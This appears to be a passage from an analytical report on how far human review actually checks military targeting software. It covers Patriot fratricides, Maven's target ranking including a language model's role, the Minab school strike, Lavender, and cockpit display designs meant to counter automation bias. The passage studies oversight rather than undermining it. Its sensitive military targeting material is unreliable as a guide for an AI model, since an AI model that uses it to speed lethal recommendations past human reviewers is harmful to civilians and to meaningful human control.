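| Reliability | d/a must exceed | If the pilot corrects every wrong suggestion, a must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 43% |
| 90% | 9 | 11% |
| 97% | 32 | 3.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 1.0% |

The 70 and 97 per cent rows match two of the DASH programs. A reviewer with fairly poor judgement could still improve on the weaker program's results. With the stronger one, a reviewer who rejected one in every 100 valid plans would have to repair about a third of the invalid ones to keep the number of valid plans the same. But that program reached 97 per cent on data its developers had prepared, and it might have been much less reliable with untidy data. The value of a reviewer's check depends on how reliable the program is in the situation at hand, which may not have been measured.

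If a pilot ignores the software and is right in a share h of cases, whether or not the software is right, then d = h and a = 1 − h. The condition reduces to h > r, so such a pilot improves on the software only by being more accurate than it is. A less accurate pilot can still help, but only by overruling the software mainly when it is wrong.

For example, suppose 80 of 100 cases are ordinary and the software is right in 98 per cent of them, while the other 20 are unusual and it is right in 58 per cent. Overall, it is right 90 per cent of the time. A pilot accepts every suggestion in the ordinary cases. In the unusual ones, the pilot wrongly overrules 10 per cent of the right suggestions and corrects half of the wrong ones. Together, the pilot and the software are right about 93 per cent of the time. This improvement depends on the pilot recognising the unusual cases, which is easiest when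 the pilot has information the software lacks, such as a change of mission received by radio.

Correcting a ranking is also harder than correcting a two-way identification. A cadet who rejected a wrong "friendly" had only one other answer to give, which was the right one. A pilot with six contacts who rejects the top one must still choose among the other five or decide to attack none of them. If the pilot rejects 60 per cent of the wrong suggestions but then makes the right choice only two times in three, d is 0.4. With r = 0.9 and a = 0.05 as before, joint accuracy is 89.5 per cent, slightly worse than the software alone. Experiments with two-way choices may therefore make human checks look more useful than they would be with a ranked list.

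The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but some are worse than others. Suppose acting on wrong advice does k times as much harm as overruling right advice. The check then reduces total harm if d/a is greater than r/(1 − r) divided by k. In the example where the check lowered accuracy from 90 to 88.5 per cent, it would still reduce total harm if k were more than 1.5. k might be that high if following the wrong suggestion meant shooting down an airliner and overruling the right one meant a short delay. If the delay gave an enemy time to fire, k could be less than 1, and d/a would have to be higher than the original formula requires.

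## When speed and volume turn approval into a formality

A pilot can improve on the software's choice only if they have the time and information to check it. A military force can leave the formal decision with a person and still withhold both. It may set a veto window of a few seconds, send more suggestions than its staff can study, or use a display that shows a symbol without the evidence behind it. Pressure to keep pace has a similar effect, because someone who stops to check each suggestion falls behind colleagues who don't. The records will show that a human approved every target, but not whether anyone seriously considered rejecting one.

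### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. With some earlier systems, a separate command computer recommended which unit should deal with which threat. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) explains that Patriot has some of that decision-making logic built in, which lets its operators handle more threats and fire sooner. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units killed three airmen when they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as enemy missiles.

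Hawley and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory attribute the attacks on friendly aircraft to "track misclassification". The system keeps a running record, or track, of each moving object and labels it by type. The first mistake was therefore in identifying the aircraft, before anyone had to decide whether to fire. A crew that believed the label would have had good reason to shoot quickly.

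Patriot has a semi-automatic mode and an automatic mode, in which the operator hands tasks over to the computer but can take them back. In both American wars with Iraq, crews used the fully automatic mode against ballistic missiles while an operator monitored it. The researchers count those engagements as successes and describe the shootdowns as their "down side". Monitored automatic fire is closest to level 6 on the ten-level scale, where the operator has only a veto.

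The difference between requiring an operator's approval and allowing only a veto matters most when the operator is overloaded. Suppose, with invented figures, that three tracks appear at once, each must be dealt with within 60 seconds, and checking one takes 25 seconds. The operator can check two and has 10 seconds left for the third. A system that needs approval will not fire at the third track unless the operator guesses, while a system that fires unless vetoed will fire at it unchecked. Firing unchecked may be what a commander wants when the track is a ballistic missile heading for a city, but it is disastrous when the track is a friendly aircraft with the wrong label.

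Even an operator with only one track to watch may step in too late. Hawley and colleagues cite evidence that people who have been monitoring a machine are slower to notice a problem and take over than people who have been doing the work themselves. Monitors also need considerable expertise to know what the machine should be doing. Designers often give people whatever tasks the computer can't do, and together those tasks may not keep them informed about what is happening. The researchers see a contradiction in automating a task because the machine is expected to do it better than people, then relying on people to recognise when the machine is wrong.

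Major General Michael Vane, who then commanded the Army post at Fort Bliss, had asked the laboratory to look into the shootdowns. He worried that operators weren't vigilant, seemed not to take in what their displays showed, and had an "absolute trust in automation". The laboratory's staff spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train.

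In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) write that the Army's training concentrated on crew drills, which are set routines for operating the equipment. They distinguish the skill of running a system that works as it should from the skill of coping when the automation is unreliable or the situation is confusing. A crew with only the first skill could carry out every step of an engagement correctly and still shoot down a friendly aircraft. The researchers also list vague performance standards and too little feedback among the common faults of training, and they thought soldiers' career paths left too little time to build expertise.

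The official bodies reached similar conclusions. The Army's board of inquiry called for the service to re-examine how much expertise people need to operate such a lethal system. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended moving Patriot away from full automation so that operators would understand and control each engagement. It also wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios containing "unbriefed surprises". Its full report is classified, but the Army researchers published these extracts.

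The agreement between the inquiries is persuasive, although they were not wholly independent. Vane had already named trust in automation as a concern when he invited the laboratory in, and its staff specialised in human performance. Better training wouldn't have corrected the labels. An alert crew would still have needed other evidence that the track was an aircraft, and enough time to find it. The researchers argued against returning to manual control because threats now approach too fast, and air defence has become too complex, for operators to do without automation.

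Hawley and colleagues say human oversight has to be "actual and not theoretical", which is a stricter test than asking who pressed the button. They define "positive human control" as a person deciding whether to shoot by consciously working through the problem instead of going along with the system's recommendation. The definition is useful but hard to apply afterwards, because a log of button presses looks the same in both cases.

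### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

The Patriot crews had to deal with fast-moving objects. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the number of targets was also a difficulty. American staffs used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence on one screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that people previously did this work across eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Stanley demonstrated in March how the software identifies potential targets and moves them into a workflow for military leaders to consider.

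Maven also helps set priorities. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), an essay by a scholar and former naval intelligence officer, explains that Maven's algorithms find potential targets and that Claude, the Anthropic language model built into the system, helps planners sort the information and decide on targets and priorities. The Washington Post reported in March that the military was using Maven to generate and prioritise targets in the Iran operation. The published accounts do not explain how Maven ranks targets, or whether a planner sees a ranked list, a score or a single recommendation.

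The best-known figures come from the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she says that more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven, and that it could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. At 5,000 targets a day, a single reviewer working around the clock would have about 17 seconds for each. The table shows how many reviewers it would take to spend longer on each target, if each worked an eight-hour shift without a break.

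| Targets a day | One reviewer, 24 hours a day | Reviewers needed for 2 minutes each | Reviewers needed for 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 seconds each | 5 | 21 |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds each | 21 | 105 |

A staff of 21 could spend ten minutes on each target at the old rate but only two at the new one. If they kept to ten minutes, they would check about 1,000 targets a day and leave almost 4,000 unexamined. They would then have to choose which targets to check, and the obvious way would be to follow the software's order of priority. The ranking would then determine which targets people check as well as which they attack first.

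More suggestions also bring more mistakes, even if the software is as accurate as before. If 1 per cent are wrong, 1,000 suggestions contain 10 errors and 5,000 contain 50. Suppose reviewers used to catch five of the 10 and miss the other five. To still miss only five, they would have to catch 45 of the 50, with a fifth of the time for each suggestion. The 1 per cent figure is hypothetical, and nobody has published the real error rate.

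But Manson's figures describe how many targets the system can process in a day, and many of those may never reach a commander for approval. According to Georgia Tech, The Washington Post reported that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. General Michael Kurilla, a former head of US Central Command, has also said that the command built a system able to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours". Even these figures don't show how long anyone spent on a decision, since planners could have prepared many of the first day's targets beforehand, and a large staff can work on many at once. The 17 seconds therefore measures the workload and shouldn't be read as the length of an actual review.

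Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little indication of why the software had picked them. This is a second-hand account of one man's experience, and it omits how many of the targets were wrong and whether anyone reviewed them after him. Designers should worry that he could see so little of the software's reasoning, because he would have had trouble recognising a bad suggestion even if he had slowed down.

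Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and added that "AI is not making lethal decisions." In a video message reported in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who now runs Central Command, said AI tools let staff sift huge amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react." A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment," but Lyngaas points out that it leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open.

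Even if these statements are entirely accurate, they don't settle whether the human decisions are meaningful. Manson argues that commanders do make the final call, but that the process leading up to it now moves too fast for people to verify what they receive. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses before Congress made a similar point in September. They warned that an approval button alone doesn't prove control, and that the person pressing it needs the time and information to challenge a recommendation. The Pentagon could answer them by publishing how long reviews take and how often reviewers reject a recommendation.

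### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school compound in Minab, southern Iran, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The school stood on land that once belonged to a neighbouring military base.

Reported death tolls differ. In March, Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported at least 168 killed, citing the United Nations and Iranian officials. Lyngaas cites Iranian state media as giving the same number for the children alone. Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* cites the Iranian authorities for a total of 175 dead, 168 of them schoolgirls.

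Later counts are lower. In early April, Minab's general prosecutor announced a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Seventy-three of the pupils were boys, which does not fit the reports of 168 schoolgirls. The investigative outlet Drop Site News, whose reporters spoke to parents, teachers and rescuers, also counts at least 156 dead, including 120 children (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026). Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

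President Trump at first blamed Iran, without evidence. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry has since found the United States responsible, WBOI reports, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility. The full investigation began in March. Bloomberg reported in mid-October that it had been nearly complete for several months, and that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was still under way, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The public therefore knows of the inquiry's findings mostly through unnamed officials.

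Those officials describe a mistake that began years before the war. The main American intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. Commercial satellite images suggest that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. Some analysts noticed the changes in 2019, but they recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery in which the school did not appear. That account is hard to reconcile with the 2018 commercial image, unless the military's image was older than reported or much less clear.

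Some people who blame AI for the strike may mean that software chose the school as a target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) concludes that the available reporting doesn't establish this, and according to the officials, the school was on the list because of the old database entry. Others may mean that Maven moved the site up the list, but it isn't publicly known whether Maven ranked the site at all.

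Bloomberg's sources also claim that staff failed to catch the error because they relied too heavily on AI. Other causes they name are the order for a massive opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets, and the Pentagon's cuts to the teams that work to protect civilians. Any of these could have removed the check that would have found the school, and we can't tell from anonymous accounts how much each contributed. Palantir says that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. Former officials whom Livingstone quoted in March also blamed people and out-of-date information, not AI.

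American politicians disagree about what is known, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's own statements seem to conflict. On 15 October, she cited Bloomberg's reporting when she called the delay "disgraceful". The Iranian outlet ABNA24 quotes her elsewhere as saying there is "no reason to believe" AI was involved in targeting during the war, but that she needs to know for certain (*US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*). Three other senators asked for independent investigations in September. Their letter relied on press reports, and IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released did not independently establish the failures. AI's role in the strike remains a serious and fairly specific allegation.

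It is also hard to say whether the staff showed automation bias. If the analysts' notes were in a system that targeting staff didn't use, the people deciding did not have that evidence in front of them. Current satellite images might have exposed the error within minutes, but only if someone had thought to ask for them.

Adding reviewers doesn't help much in such a case. Suppose three people examine a target, and each has an even chance of noticing that it is a school. If they use separate evidence, all three will miss the error about one time in eight, but if they all read the same outdated entry, they will miss it every time, however long they spend on it. According to Fakti.bg, Palantir developed tools after the strike that re-check the original intelligence for gaps and inconsistencies. These could help if they draw on sources other than the entry they are checking.

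### The dispute over Lavender

Lavender, a system that Israel used in the Gaza war, prompted an earlier dispute about hurried approval. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of men as suspected militants. They said a reviewer might spend only about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

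Georgia Tech classes Lavender as decision support and says that humans ultimately make the decisions. The officers also described a person approving each name, but they and the military disagree about what that person did beforehand. The officers spoke anonymously about their own experience, which may not have been typical, while the military was defending its conduct and described what its rules required. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many they rejected would be better evidence than either account.

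### What staffs, missile crews and pilots have in common

A pilot has far fewer targets to assess than a staff with a queue of 5,000, but also has less time and help. The staff can divide its work, ask a lawyer or send a doubtful target back for fresh images, and a building will usually still be there the next day. A pilot alone in a fighter can do almost none of this, and the contacts keep moving while the pilot flies the aircraft. Waiting may also get the pilot killed, a risk people at desks seldom face.

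A pilot can still have just as little time for each decision. With six contacts and 30 seconds, a pilot has five seconds for each, less than a third of what the lone reviewer of 5,000 targets would have. A few contacts and a fast enemy are therefore enough to rush a pilot. Practice helps, and the pilot knows things about the mission that a distant reviewer wouldn't, but neither gives the pilot time to look at evidence that the display leaves out.

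Patriot crews are the closer comparison. They also watched fast objects through sensors and had to rely on software-generated labels. The main difference is that Patriot, in automatic mode, could fire unless its operator stepped in, whereas a priority suggestion at level 4 has no effect until the pilot acts on it. A pilot who is too busy to check can still hold fire. That protection weakens as designers automate the later steps. If the software has already pointed the radar and readied a missile, accepting its suggestion takes one press, while choosing another target means undoing some of its work.

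In all these settings, a person may approve a target without knowing how old or how doubtful its label is. A "hostile" symbol looks the same whether it is based on several good sensor readings or a single poor one, just as the entry for Minab looked like any other military site. The missiles that hit the school had no pilot, but when an aircraft carries out a strike, its crew may receive a target that analysts wrongly selected hours earlier with Maven's help. The crew might notice a playground that the analysts missed, if they fly close enough to see it.

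A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. That applies equally to a commander with a large staff and a pilot with five seconds to decide, although the pilot had no say in how the software ranks targets or how much of its evidence it shows.

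## Display designs that leave the choice with the pilot

Designers decide how a ranking works long before a flight, but they can still leave most of the choice to the pilot. Some displays handle the tedious part of the work without suggesting a target. Others show the evidence behind a suggestion, or withhold the suggestion until the pilot has looked at the contacts. All of these designs take some of the pilot's time or attention, and researchers have tested only a few of them with pilots.

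### Filtering without ranking

A filtered list removes some contacts and leaves the rest unranked. This should prevent errors of commission that come from following a wrong ranking, because the pilot has no ranking to follow. Cummings and Guerlain chose a filtered list for their Tomahawk display but did not test whether the filter itself helped.

After a filter removes some contacts, the pilot still has to compare the rest. Finding the most urgent of three contacts takes at least two comparisons, and finding the most urgent of ten takes at least nine. So a filter saves more time when it removes more contacts, but it can also hide more of them by mistake.

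Designers can make such a mistake easier to notice. The display might show "3 removed: 2 friendly, 1 out of range" and let the pilot restore all three with one button. A contact's calculated range may change within seconds, and the combat identification that labels it friendly can be wrong. A contact removed from the target list should also stay on the map, because a ground radar that no missile on board can reach may still guide a missile at the pilot.

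Pilots may take the top line of a list as advice, even if the designer didn't intend it that way. Alphabetical order reduces this risk if pilots know the list is alphabetical. Marking the remaining contacts on the map avoids a list, although the nearest contact may then stand out.

### Letting the pilot pick the sorting rule

A display can also let the pilot sort the contacts by distance, time to arrival or probability of being hostile, and show the current sorting rule above the list. This should stop pilots from mistaking an order based on one measurement for a ranking by overall importance.

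Switching between rules shows the pilot whether the top contact depends on the rule used. In the three-contact example, A comes first by distance and by probability, but B comes first by time, so a pilot who tries all three rules learns that the choice depends on what matters most at that moment. If the same contact came first under every rule, the pilot could be more confident about it, unless the rules all relied on the same faulty measurement.

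Nobody seems to have published a test of this design with pilots, and it has drawbacks. Each change takes a button press or a voice command. A pilot who sorts by distance early in the flight may forget the setting, and a fast aircraft far away will then appear near the bottom of the list. Busy pilots may also never change the designer's default rule, which would make the display an ordinary ranked list again.

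### Grouping near-equal targets

A grouped list puts contacts in the same band when the measurements cannot reliably separate them. It is meant to prevent false precision, where a pilot prefers one contact to another because of a difference smaller than the measurement error. The air-defence officers whom Liebhaber and Feher consulted asked for something similar, with "high", "medium" and "low" in place of numbers. Their request is evidence of what officers like, but nobody appears to have tested whether grouping improves pilots' decisions.

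Deciding where one group ends can be difficult. Suppose three contacts are expected to arrive in 100, 108 and 116 seconds, each plus or minus 5 seconds. Their ranges are 95 to 105, 103 to 113 and 111 to 121. The middle range overlaps both others, but the outer two do not overlap each other. If the software groups every overlapping pair, it puts all three contacts together and hides a real difference of 16 seconds between the first and the last. If it splits them, it separates two contacts that it cannot tell apart.

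Fixed time bands are simpler, but a two-minute boundary puts contacts arriving in 119 and 121 seconds into different groups, and a small change in speed can move either one across. Designers could require a contact to pass the boundary by several seconds before it changes group. This would make the list steadier but slightly out of date.

### The three contacts on three displays

Here are the contacts from the earlier example as each display might show them.

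| Display | What the pilot sees |
|---|---|
| Ranked by time to arrival | 1. B<br>2. C<br>3. A |
| Filtered, in alphabetical order | A: 20 km, 200 s, 95% hostile<br>B: 40 km, 100 s, 40% hostile<br>C: 30 km, 107 s, 50% hostile |
| Grouped by time to arrival | Soon (91–111 s): B and C, in either order<br>Later (200 s): A |

The pilot can see at a glance that B is first on the ranked list, but the list doesn't show that B's lead over C is smaller than the possible error in B's speed, or that B is probably not hostile.

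The filtered list shows that A is almost certainly hostile but will arrive last, and that B's identity is in doubt. To notice this, the pilot has to read nine numbers while flying. The filter could also have wrongly removed B, and only just kept C, if it had required at least a 50 per cent probability of being hostile.

The grouped list shows that B and C will arrive at about the same time and that A will arrive a minute and a half later. The pilot might therefore spend the first seconds finding out what B and C are, but the list doesn't show that their identity is uncertain. Grouping by probability would put A alone at the top and B and C below, so a grouped list also depends on someone's choice of what to measure. Marking doubtful identities on the list grouped by time would fix its worst omission, but would add one more symbol for each contact.

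### Showing the measurements behind a suggestion

If the software does make a suggestion, the display can show what it is based on, so that the pilot can notice when the evidence is weak or contradicts the advice. One of the researchers who interviewed the Gripen pilots in 2010 later tested this with fighter pilots, together with other colleagues. The experiment, published in 2014, concerned combat identification. Pilots had to classify an object using one of three displays:

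- text about the object, with no automated help
- the same text and the software's suggestion of what the object was
- the text, the suggestion and a graph that compared the sensor readings with uncertain values from past observations

Pilots made the most correct classifications and trusted the system most with the graph. They took longer with either display that included a suggestion than with the text alone, and reported a slightly higher workload with the graph. Their confidence in their decisions did not differ between the displays. Most thought such an aid would make them faster after more training with it.

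This is among the most relevant evidence for a cockpit, because fighter pilots took part and the design that showed most of its evidence gave the best results. But the experiment did not test the graph without a suggestion. The graph may have helped pilots check the suggestion, or it may simply have presented the data better, in which case pilots might have done as well without the suggestion. A pilot with only a few seconds also may not have the extra time.

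People who build fighter systems seem less keen on showing the data. In 2012, two of the Gripen interviewers published ten guidelines for automation in fighter aircraft, drawn mainly from earlier research. They asked seven developers to put the ten in order, with 10 points for the most important and 1 for the least, so the highest possible total was 70. These were the totals for seven of the guidelines:

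| Guideline | Points |
|---|---|
| Make the purpose of the automation clear | 61 |
| Make it cooperate with the operator, not replace the operator | 57 |
| Give relevant feedback | 49 |
| Show when data are missing or unreliable | 47 |
| Reveal the rules the automation uses | 25 |
| Show the source of a failure | 25 |
| Give access to the raw data | 18 |

One developer would have let pilots call up the raw data on request but kept it off the standard display, to avoid overloading them. Another argued that if pilots need the raw data before they can trust a system, its design is not clear enough. Both arguments are reasonable, but they come from a group of seven developers and no pilots. The guideline's low total also means only that developers found the other guidelines more important. The developers did want pilots to be able to change the software's input data and see how its answer changes.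 Doing this on the ground would be a good way for pilots to learn what a ranking depends on.

### What eight targeteers could explain

Knowing the rules behind a ranking may help people more than the developers' scores suggest. Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin (1989), in *User-Interaction with Self-Learning Systems*, tested this with eight US Air Force targeteers, staff who select targets for air strikes, with 2 to 12 years' experience. A simulated expert system had ranked enemy airbases for attack over three days, and the targeteers had to work out the reasons for its rankings.

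The system scored an attack by dividing the number of enemy sorties it would prevent by the number of friendly sorties it would need, a sortie being one flight by one aircraft. In an example from the instructions, a base can launch 15 sorties a day. Three successive attacks reduce its capacity to 90, 90 and 85 per cent of what it was before each attack, so it can still launch 15 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 = 10.3 sorties, 4.7 fewer than before. The attacks would take 57 sorties by F-16s or 28 by F-111s, an average of about 43, so the score is 4.7 ÷ 43 = 0.11.

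All eight targeteers received an explanation of these calculations and the expert estimates behind them. Four also received a one-page summary of the steps in order. For each day's three highest-ranked bases, they picked the factors behind the base's high priority from a list and ranked the parts of the base by how much each had contributed to that priority.

| | With the summary | Without it |
|---|---|---|
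| Factors judged correctly | 111 of 172 (65%) | 96 of 172 (56%) |
| Pairs of parts put in the right order | 130 of 220 (59%) | 107 of 220 (49%) |

Guessing would put about half the pairs in the right order, so the targeteers without the summary did no better than chance on that task. The summary seemed to help a little, but the difference was not statistically significant. Individual scores for the factors ranged from 17 to 37 out of 43. Even with the summary, experienced staff poorly understood why the system ranked one target above another.

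Some of the difficulty came from the system. Tolcott and colleagues noticed only when they marked the answers that it gave a high value to attacking unsheltered aircraft at bases with only one or two of them, which contradicted any reasonable judgement. They had also listed a factor that could never be a correct answer, and nearly everyone had chosen it. Leaving out these items raised both groups' scores, and the summary group stayed ahead. The late discovery of the fault shows how easily a bad rule in a ranking can go unnoticed.

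The researchers also varied how they presented the data. Half the targeteers had maps and a separate page for each base, which matched how an expert had described the job. The other half had large tables covering all the bases, which matched how the software worked. Neither format was clearly better. Those with the tables consulted the underlying expert estimates 153 times, compared with 46 times for the others, but the extra checking did not clearly help. Of the four who consulted the estimates most, two had the best scores for identifying factors and two had the worst.

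Some targeteers disagreed with the system's aims. It counted effects two or three days ahead, but some of them would have attacked aircraft or command posts at once. Tolcott and colleagues recommended a display that puts the user's choice beside the system's. It would show the two overall scores first, then the factors and the formula on request. It would also highlight any value that had changed since the user last looked.

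A pilot could use the simplest level of such a comparison. If the pilot asked why B ranks above C, the display would show "7 seconds sooner" instead of a full table. The more detailed levels take too long to use in flight. The targeteers had two hours and still struggled, so pilots need to learn how a ranking works before they take off.

### Current confidence and mission context

A pilot can learn from a single reliability figure how often the system is correct on average, but not whether it is likely to be correct at the moment. One remedy is to display the system's current confidence and how it has changed over the last few minutes. McGuirl and Sarter tested this in 2006 with pilots who flew simulated approaches in icing, as in Sarter's earlier experiment with Schroeder. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw continual updates of its confidence. The pilots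 with the updated display had fewer ice-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working.

A display like this helps most if accuracy varies between situations, because the pilot could then use a drop in confidence to spot cases unusual enough to check.

But the confidence figure may be as wrong as the software's assessment of the target. If an enemy has deceived the sensors, the software may give a wrong answer with high confidence. The label also has to state what the confidence refers to. In the three-contact example, the software could show 83 per cent confidence that B will arrive before C, and a hurried pilot might take that as 83 per cent support for attacking B.

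Displays can add mission context to show why advice may not apply. The 2014 experiment by Rovira and colleagues tested this with 17 participants and advice that was right 80 per cent of the time. Context made wrong recommendations less harmful, but it recovered only part of the performance lost to them.

A fighter's display might show "assumes planned route" beside the ranking. A pilot who had just left that route would then know that the ranking might be out of date. This partly answers the Gripen pilots' objection that software has no information about where they intend to fly. Such labels cover only the assumptions that the designer thought to list, and each one takes up space on the screen.

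### When explanations raise trust without improving accuracy

Explanations can also make people accept more wrong advice. In 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who learned why an aid might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more, even when it didn't deserve that trust. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite later work by Vered and others in which explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them accept more.

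The US Army Research Laboratory found both effects in two experiments. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) asked people to supervise a simulated convoy of three vehicles while software recommended route changes, some of them wrong. Participants saw different amounts of the software's reasoning.

In one experiment, participants had information about events on the current route but not on the alternative. Seeing the software's reasons made them less complacent. When the researchers added more information that made the situation ambiguous, complacency rose again, performance fell, and participants' trust matched the software's real accuracy less well.

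In the other experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. The reasons had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Performance was again worse with the ambiguous information, and participants decided faster even though they had more to read. They may have stopped trying to work out the answer and accepted the recommendation.

These participants were not pilots, and the convoy moved more slowly than a fighter, but the results suggest designers should not assume that a fuller explanation is safer. Wright and colleagues thought some of the harm might disappear if operators knew more about the situation itself. A pilot can use an explanation of why B ranks first to judge the software's reasoning, but may still need independent information about B to discover that the reasoning started from a wrong identification.

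### The pilot's own choice first

A display can withhold its suggestion until the pilot has picked a target. The delay should reduce anchoring, because the pilot inspects the contacts before seeing the suggestion. The targeteers did much the same without being told to. They typically worked out their own answer, compared it with the system's and then asked about the difference.

The pilot can use disagreements with the software to decide where to spend time checking. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software is right in 90 cases out of 100, the pilot is right in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated.

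| | Pilot right | Pilot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 72 | 18 |
| Software wrong | 8 | 2 |

The pilot and the software disagree in the 18 cases where only the software is right and the 8 where only the pilot is right. They may also disagree in the last 2, if they pick different wrong targets. Rechecking only the disagreements means reviewing about a quarter of the cases, which include at least eight of the software's ten mistakes. The pilot should also expect to be wrong in about two out of three disagreements, which is a good reason not to dismiss the software out of pride.

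The benefit depends on the pilot and the software making unrelated mistakes. If a wrong "hostile" label leads both to the same wrong target, the display will raise no alarm. It helps if they use different methods. In a 1987 experiment that Tolcott and colleagues describe, Lehner and Zirk paired people with an expert system. Those who understood how the system worked did better when their own method differed from the system's than when it matched.

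Evidence from a simulation also suggests that pilots gain from doing their own checking. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist in the 1992 study told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75 per cent did so. With a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake. The traditional checklist may have kept pilots looking at the engine instruments.

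The main drawback of this design is the time it takes. A pilot who needs five seconds to choose and three more to compare cannot use it with six seconds left. A pilot who has already picked a target may also stick with it against good advice. A less demanding version would let the pilot select a target in the normal way and raise an alert only if the software ranked another target much higher. It would add no work when the pilot's choice matched the software's, but it would need a threshold for alerts, and a low one would produce false alarms that people learn to ignore.

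### Prompts and warnings that question a decision

A reflection machine is software that asks users questions about a recommendation before they act on it, to make them think the decision through again. It might ask why the system made the recommendation, whether the evidence could be read another way, or what the system left out. Jovchevski and colleagues argue for the idea on philosophical grounds and did not test it themselves.

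They accept that it needs at least a little time to reflect and may not suit decisions that people make within seconds. That rules out most uses during air combat, such as when a pilot faces an incoming missile. They see more scope for it earlier in a military operation, when someone has time to question the assumptions behind a target. For example, staff choosing a fixed target the day before a strike could reasonably answer a question such as "What else could this building be?"

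If the same question appears before every decision, people will learn which answer dismisses it. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest varying the follow-up questions according to what the user wrote, perhaps with a language model. They also warn that users and the model could adapt to each other until the questions no longer challenged the users.

Another tool they discuss, the defeater, may suit a cockpit better because it is a statement that needs no answer. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the data behind a suggestion, such as "heading based on one reading, 8 seconds old". A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion, such as "on a civil air route". Either could fit on one line beside the marked contact. Too many defeaters would overload pilots or teach them to ignore the messages, and the right number is still unknown. The software can also display only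 those contradictions that are in its data.

Procedures outside the display matter too. In experiments that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, people held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of commission and omission, but holding people accountable for how well they tracked a target did not help. An air force that scores pilots on speed may therefore lose the benefit of a careful display. Jovchevski and colleagues also point out that requiring a written reason only from those who reject a recommendation makes disagreement burdensome. It would be fairer to ask for reasons for a sample of both acceptances and rejections, and the pilot could give them after landing.

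### Authority that the pilot sets in advance

All these designs fix in advance how much help the pilot gets, but the British Ministry of Defence's Cognitive Cockpit project let the pilot decide. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a 2002 paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, describes a system in which the pilot makes a "contract" with the computer for each task, usually while planning the mission. The contract sets one of six levels of help.

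| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| Commanded | Nothing; the pilot does the task |
| At call | Advises only when the pilot asks |
| Advisory | Advises without being asked |
| In support | Advises, and acts if the pilot authorises it |
| Direct support | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action |
| Automatic | Acts; the pilot can interrupt |

Different tasks can have different levels. A pilot could leave decoy flares at "direct support", because a delay in releasing them may be fatal, and set target ranking to "at call", so that no box appears around a contact until the pilot asks for one. The pilot could then look first without any forced delay.

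The pilot can change a level in flight, and so can the computer under conditions the pilot agreed to beforehand. In the project's demonstration mission, the computer estimates how well the pilot is coping from measures such as gaze, heart rate and brain activity. After two missile attacks and a fuel leak, it rates the pilot as stressed. It raises jamming and flares from "in support" to "direct support", but lowers evasive manoeuvres to "advisory" because fuel is short. The pilot can ask for the reason and overrule the change.

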